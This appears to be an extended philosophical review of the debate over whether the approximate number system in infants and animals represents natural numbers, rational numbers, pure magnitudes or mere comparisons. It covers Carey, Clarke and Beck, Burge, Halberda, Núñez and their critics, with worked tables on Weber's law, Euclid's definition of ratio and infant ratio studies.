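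Carey's account of how children learn to count explains why her standard is so strict. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" but hand over a fistful of toys when someone asks for three. They first learn the list as a string of words in a fixed order. Over many months they learn what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Carey thinks they learn these meanings by using the object-tracking system to match the objects in front of them one by one with a small set held in memory. Eventually they notice that the next word in the list always goes with one more object, and extend this pattern to the rest of the list. Carey calls this bootstrapping, because the child ends up with a concept that none of the earlier systems could express. On this account, children acquire the concept of natural number by learning to count, so they cannot have had it as infants.

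Beck endorsed Carey's arguments in 2015 but later came to think they were unsound. Clarke and Beck agree that a conceptual change takes place when children learn to count, but deny that this shows the earlier system represents something other than number. Vision is poor at telling 80 centimetres from 81, but we do not conclude that it fails to represent distance. They also think Carey's point about the successor function depends on the strong sensitivity principle. Even if having a successor is essential to a number, it does not follow that a system must be sensitive to this to represent the number.

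Uneven spacing is also weak evidence about what the system represents. A slide rule has a logarithmic scale, with 5 and 6 closer together than 4 and 5, but engineers used slide rules for centuries to calculate with numbers. It is also uncertain whether the spacing in the brain is uneven, because the linear model predicts almost the same errors as the logarithmic one.

But numbers differ from distances in a way that favours Carey. Having a next number is part of what makes eight a natural number, whereas there is no next distance after 80 centimetres for vision to fail to represent. Her arguments therefore support the narrower conclusion that infants and animals do not represent numbers *as* members of a series in which each is one more than the last. Clarke and Beck can accept this, since they hold that the system represents numbers under a mode of presentation that leaves out much of what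 a schoolchild knows about them.

Carey herself occasionally writes that the approximate number system represents cardinal numbers, the numbers that answer the question "how many?". Burge objects that this is hard to reconcile with her denial that it represents natural numbers, because mathematicians often identify the natural numbers with the finite cardinals. The philosopher Brian Ball has suggested that both claims could hold, because natural numbers might be defined by the successor function and cardinal numbers by one-to-one correspondence. Two collections are in one-to-one correspondence, and so have the same number, if each member of one can be paired with a single member of the other, with none left over. Carey could then say that the system is sensitive to one-to-one correspondence but not to the successor function. However, she and David Barner wrote in 2019 that the system lacks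 any mechanism like one-to-one correspondence for establishing that two sets are exactly equal, so she does not seem able to say this.

Clarke and Beck think a noisy system could match items one to one and make mistakes. They doubt that the analog magnitude system works this way, but for a reason unrelated to its imprecision. In one of Barth and colleagues' experiments, preschoolers saw some dots, watched a cover hide them, and then compared them with a new set of visible dots. The displays held up to 58 dots, but visual memory keeps track of only three or four separate objects. The children could not have paired the hidden dots with the visible ones, so they must have remembered some summary of how many there were.

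### Is there a point where numbers become indistinguishable?

In *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation* (2016), the psychologist Justin Halberda disputes Carey's premise that the system cannot tell eight from nine. He argues that there is no cut-off beyond which two different numbers become indistinguishable. If Weber's law holds, accuracy falls to chance only when the two numbers are equal. The table below applies the standard accuracy formula to a typical adult with a Weber fraction of 0.15. The last column gives the approximate number of trials needed for the expected score to be statistically significantly above 50 percent at the 5 percent level.

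| Pair | Correct | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 71.0% | 22 |
| 22 and 23 | 58.3% | 140 |
| 99 and 100 | 51.9% | 2,700 |
| 999 and 1,000 | 50.2% | 270,000 |

Carey's example of eight and nine is therefore wrong for adults, if she means that they do no better than chance. The claim is almost impossible to test for 999 and 1,000. At one trial every three seconds, 270,000 trials would take about 225 hours and give only an even chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 550,000 trials. The experiment might also test the wrong system, because when dots are too crowded to pick out individually, people seem to judge them as a texture, and their accuracy then follows a square-root law instead of Weber's law.

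Halberda's evidence comes from much easier comparisons. More than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85 judged which of two briefly flashed collections had more dots, at four ratios. Their average accuracy fell gradually from the easiest ratio, 2:1, to the hardest, 8:7, but stayed above chance. Halberda also plots data from a 1965 experiment in which a pigeon was right about 70 percent of the time with 45 against 50. He predicts that infants would succeed at ratios they now appear to fail, given enough trials or a better procedure. These results fit a smooth curve, but they do not show what happens very close to a ratio of one. Halberda allows that people may fall to chance on very hard trials because they give up, which would make any true cut-off harder to detect.

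If there is no cut-off, the system responds slightly differently, on average, to 999 and 1,000 items, so any argument that assumes it cannot distinguish them fails. But this difference is not evidence that the system represents number in particular. A kitchen scale with a random error of several grams will also give a higher average reading for 1,000 grams of flour than for 999, over enough weighings. The same is true of any noisy device whose average output rises with what it measures, including a detector of area. Also, it is the experimenter who averages the responses. An animal that looks once at nine berries and once at eight gets two noisy values, which will be in the wrong order 29 percent of the time. Carey could therefore argue instead that one look does not reliably reveal the difference. That is true, but she would then need the strong sensitivity principle to conclude that the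 system does not represent eight or nine.

Halberda goes further and argues that the content of the system's representations is exact. He asks readers to face a wall a few metres away, close their eyes and walk towards it. With each step they become less sure how far they have gone. In rats moving in the dark, activity in the neurons that code position also becomes more spread out. Yet people still take themselves to be in one exact place, though they are unsure which, and do not expect to sink gradually into the wall. Halberda thinks the number system likewise estimates a single true value and signals how confident to be in that estimate. A creature could then think that nine is more than eight even if it often failed to tell which of two collections had nine.

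The example shows that being uncertain about a quantity is different from believing that the quantity is blurry. But the expectation that there is one true value may not come from the system that estimates distance. Adults know that walls are solid and that bodies do not spread out, and they could apply this knowledge to a spatial estimate that was itself vague. Halberda does not claim to have explained how children learn the integers, and he accepts that they may need other concepts to do so, such as one and successor.

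The content might also be a range, so that a person who sees ten dots represents "8 to 12", or a probability distribution that peaks at ten. Clarke and Beck are open to this but point out that it cannot explain all of the imprecision. If people always represented the correct range, they could report its midpoint and would always answer "ten". Some of the noise must therefore affect which range or estimate the system produces on a given look. The content can be numerical even if it is a range, since "8 to 12" is a range of numbers.

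### Núñez on exactness and symbols

Rafael Núñez thinks that performing above chance is far too low a standard. In *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), he writes that basic competence with eight requires treating it as "categorically different" from seven, not just likely to be different. He notes that animals rarely reach this standard even after long training. Training a monkey to match quantities can take more than four months and 20,000 trials, after which it distinguishes quantities in a 3:4 ratio with 75 percent accuracy.

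Núñez lists seven minimal criteria for number, taken from the counting sequence. A number quantifies exactly, applies to any kind of thing, specifies how many things there are, can mark a position in an order, stands in relations to other numbers, combines with them in operations such as addition, and has a symbol that refers to it. He reserves "numerical" for abilities with these features and coined "quantical" for the abilities that infants and animals have. He regards quantical abilities as preconditions for arithmetic, just as a sense of balance is a precondition for snowboarding even though it did not evolve for snowboarding and is not about it.

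Núñez supports this view with evidence that exact numbers depend on culture. In a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, 139 had no number words above three or four. In another study, speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, named collections of one to fifteen dots. They used the same expression more than 90 percent of the time only for one and two dots. They began to use a word meaning roughly "some" at five dots and preferred a word meaning roughly "many" beyond twelve. Núñez also reports that children grasp that every number has a successor only years after they learn to count.

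This is good evidence against Núñez's main target, the claim that evolution gave humans arithmetic, but it bears less directly on what the approximate number system represents. The Mundurukú compared quantities about as well as people whose languages have many number words. Núñez suggests that they may rely on efficient use of words such as "some" and "many", but infants and rats perform similar comparisons without any words. The snowboarding analogy also assumes part of what is in dispute, because a sense of how many berries are on a bush could be about their number, whereas balance is clearly not about snowboarding.

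Núñez's distinction between the numerical and the quantical cannot rest on exactness, because he counts subitizing, the rapid recognition of one to about four items, as quantical even though he describes it as exact. In a 2021 commentary on Clarke and Beck, Núñez and three colleagues said that the distinction does not rest on precision. According to Clarke and Beck, its core is now symbolic reference, which means the use of public symbols such as spoken words or written numerals and excludes symbols internal to the brain.

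Clarke and Beck say that this claim has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, people who master public number symbols gain abilities that nobody has without them, which both sides accept. On the strong reading, a creature without such symbols cannot represent numbers at all. The strong reading needs an argument beyond the list of criteria, because requiring a public symbol rules out infants and animals by definition. Núñez defines a number as an "exact symbolic quantifier" that designates how many things are in a collection. This reasonably describes the word "seven" or an adult's concept of seven. But the number of apples on a table does not depend on whether anyone has a word for it, so defenders of the strong reading still have to explain why perceiving that number should require a word.

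"Quantical" also covers too many different abilities to explain what the approximate number system does. Clarke and Beck illustrate this with an experiment by Plotnik and colleagues (2019), in which elephants chose between two buckets of sunflower seeds. Holes in the lids let them smell the seeds but not see them. The elephants tended to choose the bucket with more seeds, and their accuracy depended on the ratio, as Weber's law requires. Plotnik and colleagues took this as support for a number sense in elephants, but the bucket with more seeds presumably also smelled more strongly. Experiments could determine whether the elephants responded to number or to smell. The term "quantical" does not distinguish between these abilities, because both are imprecise, concern quantity and do without public symbols.

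### A narrower principle

The critic's best remaining option is a narrower principle, on which only canonical representation of a thing requires sensitivity to the properties that define it. A canonical representation picks a thing out by those properties. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke has defended a view of this kind, which Clarke and Beck discuss briefly. "Forty-seven" is a canonical way to think of a number, because anyone who understands it knows where the number comes in the series. "The number of coins in that jar" may pick out the same number, but it isn't canonical, because someone can understand the phrase without knowing which number it is.

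This principle avoids the counterexamples to the strong sensitivity principle, since wanting a glass of water does not involve thinking of water as H₂O. It also explains what children gain when they learn to count. But it is not enough to make the argument from imprecision work. If exactness is part of what defines a number, the principle implies that the approximate number system does not represent numbers canonically, a conclusion Clarke and Beck already accept. The critic would also have to show that numbers can only be represented canonically. The jar of coins suggests otherwise, since a person who wonders whether the number of coins in the jar is even is wondering about a number without knowing which number it is.

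The critic could drop the restriction and require sensitivity to defining properties in every case. Clarke and Beck object that this depends on a controversial view about definitions, which philosophers such as W. V. O. Quine and Jerry Fodor have attacked. This requirement would also bring back the problem about distance if denseness is part of what defines distance.

A better reason to treat numbers as a special case is that they are abstract and affect nobody's senses. People can think about water while knowing little about it, partly because water affects their senses. It might seem that only a grasp of numbers' definitions could connect a mind to them. Clarke and Beck reply that nobody perceives the number seven on its own. People perceive a group of apples and attribute to it the property of being seven in number, much as they perceive one apple and attribute redness to it. The apples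 affect the senses in both cases. This removes the special difficulty about numbers, but it does not show that the property people attribute is number rather than something similar.

In his commentary, Peacocke does not treat imprecision as a reason to deny that the system represents numbers. According to Clarke and Beck, he describes its representations as having the form "roughly that many Fs", where the Fs are whatever is being counted. These representations do not refer to one specific number, are not canonical, and do not allow someone to recognise reliably that two collections seen at different times have the same number. Peacocke thinks one of these limitations could occur without another, so a different perceptual system might represent "that many Fs" exactly but still lack a canonical way to think of the number. Clarke and Beck are unsure what would make such a representation exact.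 If exactness meant being able to tell that number from all others, as a person with perfect pitch can identify a note, the system should also be able to recognise the number when it appeared again.

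## Does the system represent pure magnitudes instead of numbers?

An imprecise system can still represent numbers, but its content might be better described as something other than number. Tyler Burge makes the most developed proposal of this kind in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks the approximate number system represents pure magnitudes, which stand in ratios to one another as numbers do but are not specifically numbers, lengths, durations or any other kind of quantity. Clarke and Beck consider this the leading competitor to their own view.

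### Euclid's definition of ratio

Burge took the idea from a theory that historians attribute to the Greek mathematician Eudoxus and that Euclid set out in the *Elements*. The Pythagoreans had noticed that no two whole numbers stand in the same ratio as the side and the diagonal of a square. To compare such ratios, mathematicians needed a definition that did not first assign a number to each length. Euclid's definition compares multiples instead. In modern notation, a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n,

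- ma > nb exactly when mc > nd,
- ma = nb exactly when mc = nd, and
- ma < nb exactly when mc < nd.

Let a and b be collections of two and three dots, and let c and d be lines of 2 and 3 centimetres. Then m copies of a contain 2m dots, and n copies of b contain 3n. Similarly, m copies of c laid end to end measure 2m centimetres, and n copies of d measure 3n. In both cases we are comparing 2m with 3n, so the result (more, equal or less) is the same for dots and lines, whatever m and n are. The table shows three cases, with lines of 5 and 7 centimetres for contrast.

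| m | n | 2 dots and 3 dots | 2 cm and 3 cm | 5 cm and 7 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 < 3 | 2 < 3 | 5 < 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 > 3 | 4 > 3 | 10 > 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 = 6 | 6 = 6 | 15 > 14 |

One disagreement is enough to show that two ratios differ, and the bottom row has one for 5 to 7.

The definition requires only quantities of the same kind that we can add and put in order, so it never compares a dot with a centimetre. It applies equally to numbers, lengths, weights and durations. It also works for the side and diagonal of a square, even though no whole number of sides equals a whole number of diagonals. Three sides are longer than two diagonals, seven sides are shorter than five diagonals, and we can order every other pair of multiples in the same way.

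In the Greek theory of ratios, as Clarke and Beck describe it, pure magnitude is a genus that covers both continuous magnitudes, such as length and weight, and discrete ones, which include the natural numbers. Burge conjectures that in developing this general theory, the Greeks were formalising abilities that animals and children already had. On his view, someone who glances at two flocks of birds represents one as larger than the other in some rough ratio, but the representation does not specify whether the quantities are discrete or continuous.

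### Is the hypothesis more economical?

Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021), in *Representation of pure magnitudes in ANS*, argue that pure magnitudes explain the evidence more economically than numbers do. Their first reason, as Clarke and Beck report it, is that the system does not count, match items one to one or apply a successor operation. Natural numbers have the structure for all of these, whereas pure magnitudes have only the structure that the system uses. Clarke and Beck reply that pure magnitudes also have surplus structure. They are extremely fine-grained, because the theory has to cover ratios such as that of a square's side to its diagonal, and there is no evidence that the system is sensitive to such ratios.

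Each side is right that the other takes the system to represent something with features the system is not sensitive to, so economy does not favour either view. Clarke and Beck could not object on this ground alone anyway, because they deny that a system must be sensitive to everything essential to what it represents.

Gross and colleagues' second reason is that we need pure magnitudes to explain other kinds of perception. People who look at a piano see how long it is, but they don't see its length in metres or feet. Gross and colleagues take this to show that perception represents length with pure magnitudes. If so, extending pure magnitudes to the approximate number system would not require a new kind of representation. Clarke and Beck answer that length itself has no units, so perception can represent length without units and without pure magnitudes. They add that the argument works only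 if perception uses the same elements to represent length and number. Against that assumption, they cite Odic (2018), who found that precision for number and precision for continuous magnitudes develop along different paths in childhood. This evidence is fairly weak, because two systems could develop separately and still use the same kind of representation.

### An imprecise unit

In *The representations of the approximate number system* (2021), Buijsman combines Burge's proposal with an explanation of why the system is approximate. He locates the imprecision in the vehicle, where the unit of measurement has no precise value. If the unit can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, ten units are between 9 and 11 and a hundred units are between 90 and 110, so the spread grows in proportion to the quantity, as Weber's law requires. However, if both collections in a comparison were measured with the same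 unit, its imprecision would cancel out, because 23 units exceed 22 whatever the unit is. His account can therefore explain people's errors only if the unit can differ from one collection to the next.

Buijsman argues that this kind of imprecision suits magnitudes better than numbers. We can measure length in centimetres or inches, but he thinks no other unit for natural numbers is as good as 1. Clarke and Beck doubt this, since people buy bagels by the dozen. They add that even if a single natural number cannot be indeterminate, a range such as 5 to 9 can. The variable unit also produces the same proportional scatter as the linear model of the system, and psychologists state that model in terms of numbers. An imprecise unit may therefore explain Weber's law, but it gives no reason to prefer pure magnitudes.

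### What counts as one item

The main argument against pure magnitudes depends on number being second-order. The logician Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1884 that a collection has a number only relative to a sortal, a concept that specifies what to count. Clarke and Beck give the example of a group entering a restaurant, which is one party, four couples and eight people.

Pure magnitude is a general kind that includes both second-order quantities, such as number, and first-order ones, such as weight, so representing something merely as a pure magnitude does not require a sortal (a concept that specifies what to count). But the approximate number system seems to use one, because people's estimates drop when thin lines join dots into dumbbells. To explain this, Clarke and Beck propose that vision divides a scene into bounded, coherent, continuous wholes, called "Spelke objects" after the psychologist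 Elizabeth Spelke, and that the system enumerates these by default. Each dumbbell is one such object. With other inputs, the system enumerates other things, such as a rabbit's jumps, a series of tones or a person's own hand taps.

Aulet and Lourenco object that if the system had this second-order character, people should find it just as easy to keep perceiving the number of dots. Clarke and Beck reply that a system can depend on a sortal even if people can't choose that sortal.

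In *Second-order characteristics don't favor a number-representing ANS*, Buijsman (2021) attributes the effect to interference from the object-tracking system. That could explain the results of He, Zhang and colleagues, who never joined more than two pairs of items, but not the effect in displays with far more joined items.

Buijsman has a better reply to Clarke and Beck's argument about elephants that chose between buckets of seeds by smell. Clarke and Beck claim that only a view that recognises the second-order character of number can explain why these choices are poor evidence of a number sense. Buijsman thinks the system combines information from several senses into a pure magnitude. An elephant that can solve the task by smell alone does not need to combine information across senses, so his view also explains why the experiment is inconclusive.

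The dumbbell effect alone does not prove that the system represents number. Average item size also depends on what counts as one item, and average size is not a number. Evidence for number must also show that, when what counts as one item is held fixed, judgments follow how many items there are even as their size and spacing change.

### The genus or the species

Gross and colleagues accept that the system depends on a sortal, but they think pure magnitudes can accommodate this. In their view, perception uses pure magnitudes to measure distance, weight, duration and "aggregate membership", and only the last requires a sortal. Unlike a set, which is abstract, an aggregate is a collection with a place in space and time, such as the berries on a bush.

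Clarke and Beck reply that if the system represents the genus, their objection stands, because the genus does not distinguish second-order quantities from first-order ones. If it represents only the species that measures aggregate membership, it represents natural numbers under another name. The Greeks held that numbers consist of discrete units. Mathematicians first defined number by one-to-one correspondence or the successor relation in the late nineteenth century, but that does not mean the Greeks were talking about something else.

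The dilemma omits a possibility that may be close to what Gross and colleagues have in mind. A hiker who sees a fox in the distance may see it only as an animal. Similarly, the system could pick out the number of berries on a bush but represent it only as a magnitude. Ball defends a version of this idea in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*. He agrees with Clarke and Beck that no magnitude is itself indeterminate between discrete and continuous. But he thinks the system might represent the size of a collection, which is in fact numerical, without representing it as discrete.

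Ball also suggests looking at which operations the system performs. If it only compares, adds and subtracts, nothing in its processing marks the quantity as discrete, because those operations make equal sense for lengths. Sensitivity to one-to-one correspondence or to the successor relation would be a reason to say that it represents numbers as such. Neither side claims that the system has a successor operation.

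Clarke and Beck insist that the disagreement is substantive, and compare it to the difference between a clock and a thermometer. They are right about the view that the system detects area or density, because area and number can change independently and experiments can separate them. Their claim is weaker against Gross and colleagues' version of pure magnitudes, because both sides now hold that the system measures how many members a collection has, depends on a sortal and obeys Weber's law. Whether to call the measured quantity "natural number" or "the magnitude of aggregate membership" is then mostly a verbal question.

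The remaining substantive question is how general the representation is. If its content is a pure magnitude, the element that represents a ratio of 2 to 3 between collections of dots could also represent that ratio between the lengths of two lines, and something else would have to indicate whether number or length was being measured. If its content is specifically numerical, applying it to length would be a mistake. One could train an animal to pick out a ratio with dots and then test it with line lengths. Failure would count against a shared representation, but success would not establish one, because separate systems for number and length could feed into a common mechanism for comparing ratios.

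### Comparisons and multitudes

José Luis Bermúdez proposes that the system represents something with less structure than numbers or pure magnitudes. *The number sense does not represent numbers, but cardinality comparisons* (2021) starts from the fact that we can establish that there are as many apples as oranges by pairing them off, without knowing how many there are of either. Many experiments test only whether subjects can tell which of two collections has more, or whether the two match. Bermúdez thinks a system could pass such tests by representing "more", "fewer" and "equally many", without representing how many items either collection contains.

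Clarke and Beck raise two difficulties. First, preschoolers can compare visible dots with dozens of hidden ones, far too many to remember individually and pair off. People also remember the average area of a group of dots without remembering each dot's area, so it would be unsurprising if they stored number as a summary too. Second, adults can estimate how many items are in a single array when there is no second collection for comparison, which a stored summary would also explain.

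The second difficulty is arithmetic. If a child adds the blue dots to the red dots, Bermúdez could say that the child represents the two collections combined into one. But there is evidence that animals also divide number by duration to get a rate. A bird that finds 12 seeds in 4 minutes at one patch and 10 in 2 minutes at another does better at the second, with 5 seeds a minute against 3. To work this out from number and time, the bird needs a value for each patch that it can divide by a duration, and "more seeds at the first patch" does not give it one. This objection depends on the evidence for division, and Núñez and his co-authors deny that nervous systems divide at all.

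Marshall suggests another alternative in *The number sense represents multitudes and magnitudes* (2021). A multitude is some objects taken together, such as the apples on a table. Marshall argues that whatever we explain by supposing that people perceive numbers, we can explain equally well by supposing that they perceive multitudes. He argues this partly because he thinks second-order entities cannot be perceived, and he calls the empirical claim behind Clarke and Beck's argument dubious. They reply that he does not criticise the dumbbell studies themselves, and that perception regularly goes beyond what the sense organs register, as when vision relies on assumptions about how to divide an image into objects.

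Perceiving a multitude is also not enough to explain the experiments. Clarke and Beck point out that a person can see some dots together without any impression of how many there are. Twenty dots and twenty tones are different multitudes, so a child who judges that they are about equal must represent something they have in common. Marshall could add that the child also represents the size of each multitude, but this brings back the question of what that size is.

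### What is a numerosity?

Clarke and Beck proposed dropping the word "numerosity" because psychologists rarely define it. Barth and Shusterman reply that they use it for a property of the stimulus. An array with more dots has a larger numerosity, and a "numerosity representation" is a mental representation of number that refers to this property. They call the term "shorthand" and deny that it is a hedge. They prefer it to "number", which can also mean a number word, a numeral or a mathematical entity.

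Clarke and Beck think the word "numerosity" is unnecessary. They argue that a mathematician's square differs from the shape of a square kitchen tile, but nobody says that the tile has "squareosity". The psychologist Randy Gallistel defends the word by comparing it to the terms used for light, where "luminance" refers to the physical stimulus and "brightness" to how it looks. Clarke and Beck reply that researchers who study distance and duration manage without such pairs of terms.

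Opfer, Samuels, Shapiro and Snyder draw a finer distinction between a number and the property of having that many members. "The number of women at the party is four" sounds natural, but "the number of women at the party is the number four" sounds odd. Clarke and Beck accept that the number eight may not be identical to the property of being eight in number, but they hold that perception attributes the property and that the property involves the number. Similarly, the property of being as rich as Jeff Bezos is not Jeff Bezos, but anyone who wishes to be as rich as Jeff Bezos has him in mind. So if numerosity is just the property of having a certain number of members, Clarke and Beck can accept that the system represents numerosity.

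Dos Santos (2023), in *Non-Numerical Methods of Assessing Numerosity and the Existence of the Number Sense*, argues that Clarke and Beck still confuse numerosity with number. He uses "numerosity" to mean cardinality, the size of a collection, and traces the word to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who introduced it in 1939. He takes number to be the scale on which we measure numerosity, as the metre is a scale on which we measure length. On this view, we perceive numerosity but not number, just as we see a house's area but not square feet.

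Dos Santos illustrates the difference with a meeting. The organiser can check that there are enough chairs by asking everyone to sit down, without counting anyone. If every chair is taken and nobody is left standing, the chairs can later serve as a record of attendance. When someone asks how many people came, the organiser can point at the chairs and answer "that many".

Buijsman calls a method of assessing numerosity numerical only if it is both precise and symbolic. Counting is both, whereas matching people with chairs is precise but not symbolic. The accumulator, a popular model of the approximate number system, is neither. It works like a beaker that receives a cupful of water for each item, so that the final level represents the size of the collection. The result is imprecise because the amount in each cup varies. If each cup varied independently, large collections would be relatively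 easier to judge, because overfilled and underfilled cups would partly cancel out. The model therefore produces Weber's law only if the cups for a given collection are all too large or all too small, which makes the cup an imprecise unit of the kind Buijsman describes.

Dos Santos concludes that a system of this kind would be a sense of numerosity but not of number. This conclusion is about how the system works. On what it represents, he is much closer to Clarke and Beck than to Burge, because the cardinality of a collection is how many members it has. The comparison with metres is also imperfect. If we switch from metres to feet, the figure for a wall's length changes. But dos Santos acknowledges that we have no other scale for cardinality, so once we have decided to count people and not couples, the figure for the eight diners can't change. He still disagrees with Clarke and Beck largely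 about whether to reserve the word "number" for precise symbolic systems.

### Should scientific kinds have priority?

Clarke and Beck also prefer number to its rivals because, when it is unclear what a representation refers to, they favour things that science already recognises. Burge takes the same approach when he holds that a frog's visual system represents flies and not "undetached fly parts", because biologists explain the frog's needs in terms of flies. Biologists also appeal to numbers but not to numerosities. Clarke and Beck see a double standard in responding to imprecision by proposing numerosities, since our perception of distance is also imprecise and nobody proposes that vision represents "distancosity".

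Brown objects in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not* that psychologists study minds that are often mistaken about the world. Scientists once believed in phlogiston. Children and some past scientists have had a single concept that confused heat with temperature, or weight with density. Colours and smells do not correspond neatly to physical kinds either, so Brown thinks the double standard is "a mirage". The approximate number system might be confused in a similar way. It could be driven by number when people compare dots with tones, and influenced by size or density in other situations, yet produce the same kind of output each time. The comparisons with tones show that the system does not always represent area, but they do not rule out this kind of confusion.

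Clarke and Beck reply that contrary evidence can override their preference. They think there is overwhelming evidence that children conflate heat and temperature, but no evidence that the system systematically conflates number with anything else. The relation between wavelength and perceived colour is also arbitrary, whereas the system's estimates depend on number in a lawlike way. Without some such preference, a theorist could always overfit by inventing a new content for every error.

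Brown's objection is therefore empirical. People give higher estimates when dots cover a wider region, which could be a sign of confusion or of a number system that uses correlated cues sensibly. Brown proposes checking whether people's errors in reasoning about number resemble children's confusion of weight with density. He also warns that journals are more likely to publish experiments in which one variable clearly dominates, which would make the system look less confused than it is. Until someone runs such tests, the preference for scientific kinds is a reasonable starting point but adds little evidence. It also does little to counter Burge, since Clarke and Beck concede that other hypotheses may satisfy it too.

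### The same content in a different form

If the system does represent number, something else has to explain why an infant's grasp of eight is so unlike an adult's. Clarke and Beck attribute the difference to mode of presentation. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name Venus, but people thought of the planet in two ways, so it took an astronomical discovery to establish that the names referred to the same thing. Perception and thought can also present the same thing in different ways. Someone who knows a piano's length in feet and inches may look at a wall and still not know whether the piano will fit. Likewise, a host who knows that 47 guests are coming may look at a room full of chairs and not know whether there are enough.

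Jones, Zahidi and Hutto object that modes of presentation belong to a person's beliefs and experiences, and that applying them to brain states is ad hoc. Clarke and Beck reply that brain states can carry the same content in different formats, and that converting one format into another takes computation. They also point out that the dots look numerous to the person, not just to part of their brain.

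Ball raises a harder problem. It is false that a collection of nine has eight members, but true that it has roughly eight. A difference that affects whether a representation is accurate looks like a difference in content, not just in how the system presents that content. Clarke and Beck can mostly accept this, because they allow that the system may represent a range of numbers. But then an infant's representation has a vaguer numerical content than an adult's concept of eight, so the two don't differ only in mode of presentation.

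Whether the system represents numbers or pure magnitudes also matters less for learning exact number concepts than one might expect. Buijsman has argued that if the system represents numbers, its output can link directly to numerals, whereas pure magnitudes would leave a gap. Clarke and Beck reply that a gap exists either way, because the approximate system and exact number concepts differ in format and precision. Barth and Shusterman cite evidence that children do not learn the meanings of number words by mapping them onto the approximate system's representations.

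In *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* (2021), Peacocke describes a mode of presentation between the infant's and the adult's. He argues that perceiving "that many Fs" can pick out one specific number. For example, the organiser who points at the chairs to show that "that many" people came gives the exact attendance, because each person had one chair, but might not notice that another room had the same number of chairs. The approximate number system has no such exact pairing, so it represents only "roughly that many". English distinguishes "that many berries" from "that much water", and Burge's hypothesis, in its general form, is that the system does not make this distinction.

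## If the system represents numbers, which ones?

If the approximate number system represents numbers, they could be natural, rational or real numbers. The rational numbers include the natural numbers and fractions of whole numbers, such as 1/2 and 7/2. The real numbers also include irrational numbers such as √2, which cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers. Which kind the system represents affects what we should expect it to do. A system limited to natural numbers could represent that a jar holds 16 pink sweets and 4 black ones, but not that four fifths of the sweets are pink.

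Most researchers seem to assume that the system represents natural numbers. Clarke and Beck agree that it represents at least these, because it estimates how many whole items there are. The items may be dots, tones, a rabbit's jumps or only the red circles in a display, but the correct answer is always a whole number. Whether the system represents one number or a range is a separate question, because a range can run between whole numbers, such as 5 to 9, or between non-whole numbers, such as 1.25 to 1.75.

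### The argument for real numbers

Gallistel and Gelman (2000) argued that the system represents real numbers. They even conjectured that it mostly represents irrational ones, since all but a negligible fraction of the real numbers are irrational. As Clarke and Beck reconstruct it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Duration is continuous, so only something continuous in the brain can represent it.
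2. Experiments with rats suggest that the neural magnitudes for number are indistinguishable from those for duration.
3. The vehicles for number are therefore continuous too.
4. Real numbers form a continuum and whole numbers do not, so the system represents real numbers.

The first and last steps assume that a representation's content is as finely graded as its vehicle. Laurence and Margolis (2005) reply that it need not be. The sign "√2" is discrete, yet it stands for an irrational number. Digital computers use continuously varying voltages to represent discrete values such as 0 and 1.

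The voltage example is the stronger objection to Gallistel and Gelman's argument. They could answer the other example by saying that "√2" names only one real number, and that no system of written signs could name them all. But the last step of their argument infers continuous content from a continuous vehicle, and a computer has a continuous vehicle without continuous content. A voltage represents 1 because the circuits treat every voltage within a certain band alike. To find out whether the brain does something similar, we would have to know how later processes use the neural magnitude. Language models' activations are also finely graded whatever they represent, so the fine grading doesn't show that their content is continuous.

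The first step has a similar problem. A digital stopwatch measures a continuous quantity in hundredths of a second. Clarke and Beck know of no evidence that animals represent a duration of exactly √2 seconds, or that they represent √2 as a number.

Weber's law does not require continuous vehicles either. Clarke and Beck note that the vehicle could be the number of neurons firing above some threshold, if the noise is of the right type. Suppose that about 20 neurons fire for each item, so ten items activate about 200 and a hundred items about 2,000. If each neuron varied independently, the scatter would be about √200, or 14, for ten items and √2,000, or 45, for a hundred. That is 7 percent of the first total but only 2 percent of the second, which departs from Weber's law in the same way as independently filled cups in the accumulator model. But if the excitability of all the neurons rises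 and falls together, changing the total by about 15 percent from one look to the next, the scatter is about 30 neurons for ten items and 300 for a hundred. The error then grows in proportion to the number, as Weber's law requires, even though the vehicle can only change by whole neurons.

Dramkin and Odic, in a commentary on Clarke and Beck, object to relying on behaviour because it may not reveal everything a system can represent. They would give more weight to mathematical models of performance, which treat perceptual signals as continuous. Clarke and Beck reply that modellers simplify for convenience, and that a continuous signal could still have discrete contents. The linear model described earlier supports them, since its bell curve extends below zero but nobody infers that people sometimes represent a negative number of dots.

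Gallistel now agrees that the system does not represent irrational numbers. He also holds that no physical system could represent one exactly. Clarke and Beck think this is too strong, because people do so whenever they write "π".

### Experiments on ratios

Clarke and Beck propose that the system represents rational numbers as well as natural ones. Animals and people often have to act on limited evidence, so it would help them to represent probabilities, and rational numbers are the most straightforward way to do that. Clarke and Beck support the proposal with experiments on infants, children and adults.

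McCrink and Wynn (2007) showed six-month-olds displays of blue pellets and yellow Pac-Man shapes. The numbers changed from display to display, but the ratio of pellets to shapes stayed the same. Infants who had seen a ratio of 4:1 looked longer when it changed to 2:1. They did not reliably distinguish 3:1 from 2:1. The experimenters controlled for area, so the infants could not simply have compared the amounts of blue and yellow.

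Clarke and Beck compare this with Xu and Spelke's finding that infants of the same age can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12, and suggest that one system produces both results. The table shows how the strength of the comparison depends on what the infants were tracking. Each cell gives the two values and the factor by which they differ.

| Comparison | Pellets per Pac-Man shape | Pellets as a share of all items | Pac-Man shapes as a share of all items |
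|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 and 2:1 | 4 and 2 (2.0) | 80% and 67% (1.2) | 20% and 33% (1.67) |
| 3:1 and 2:1 | 3 and 2 (1.5) | 75% and 67% (1.13) | 25% and 33% (1.33) |

The factors match Xu and Spelke's exactly if infants tracked the number of pellets per shape. The results would also fit if infants tracked the shapes' share, since their limit for numbers is between 1.5 and 2. But if they tracked the pellets' share, they noticed a difference much smaller than the smallest they can notice between numbers.

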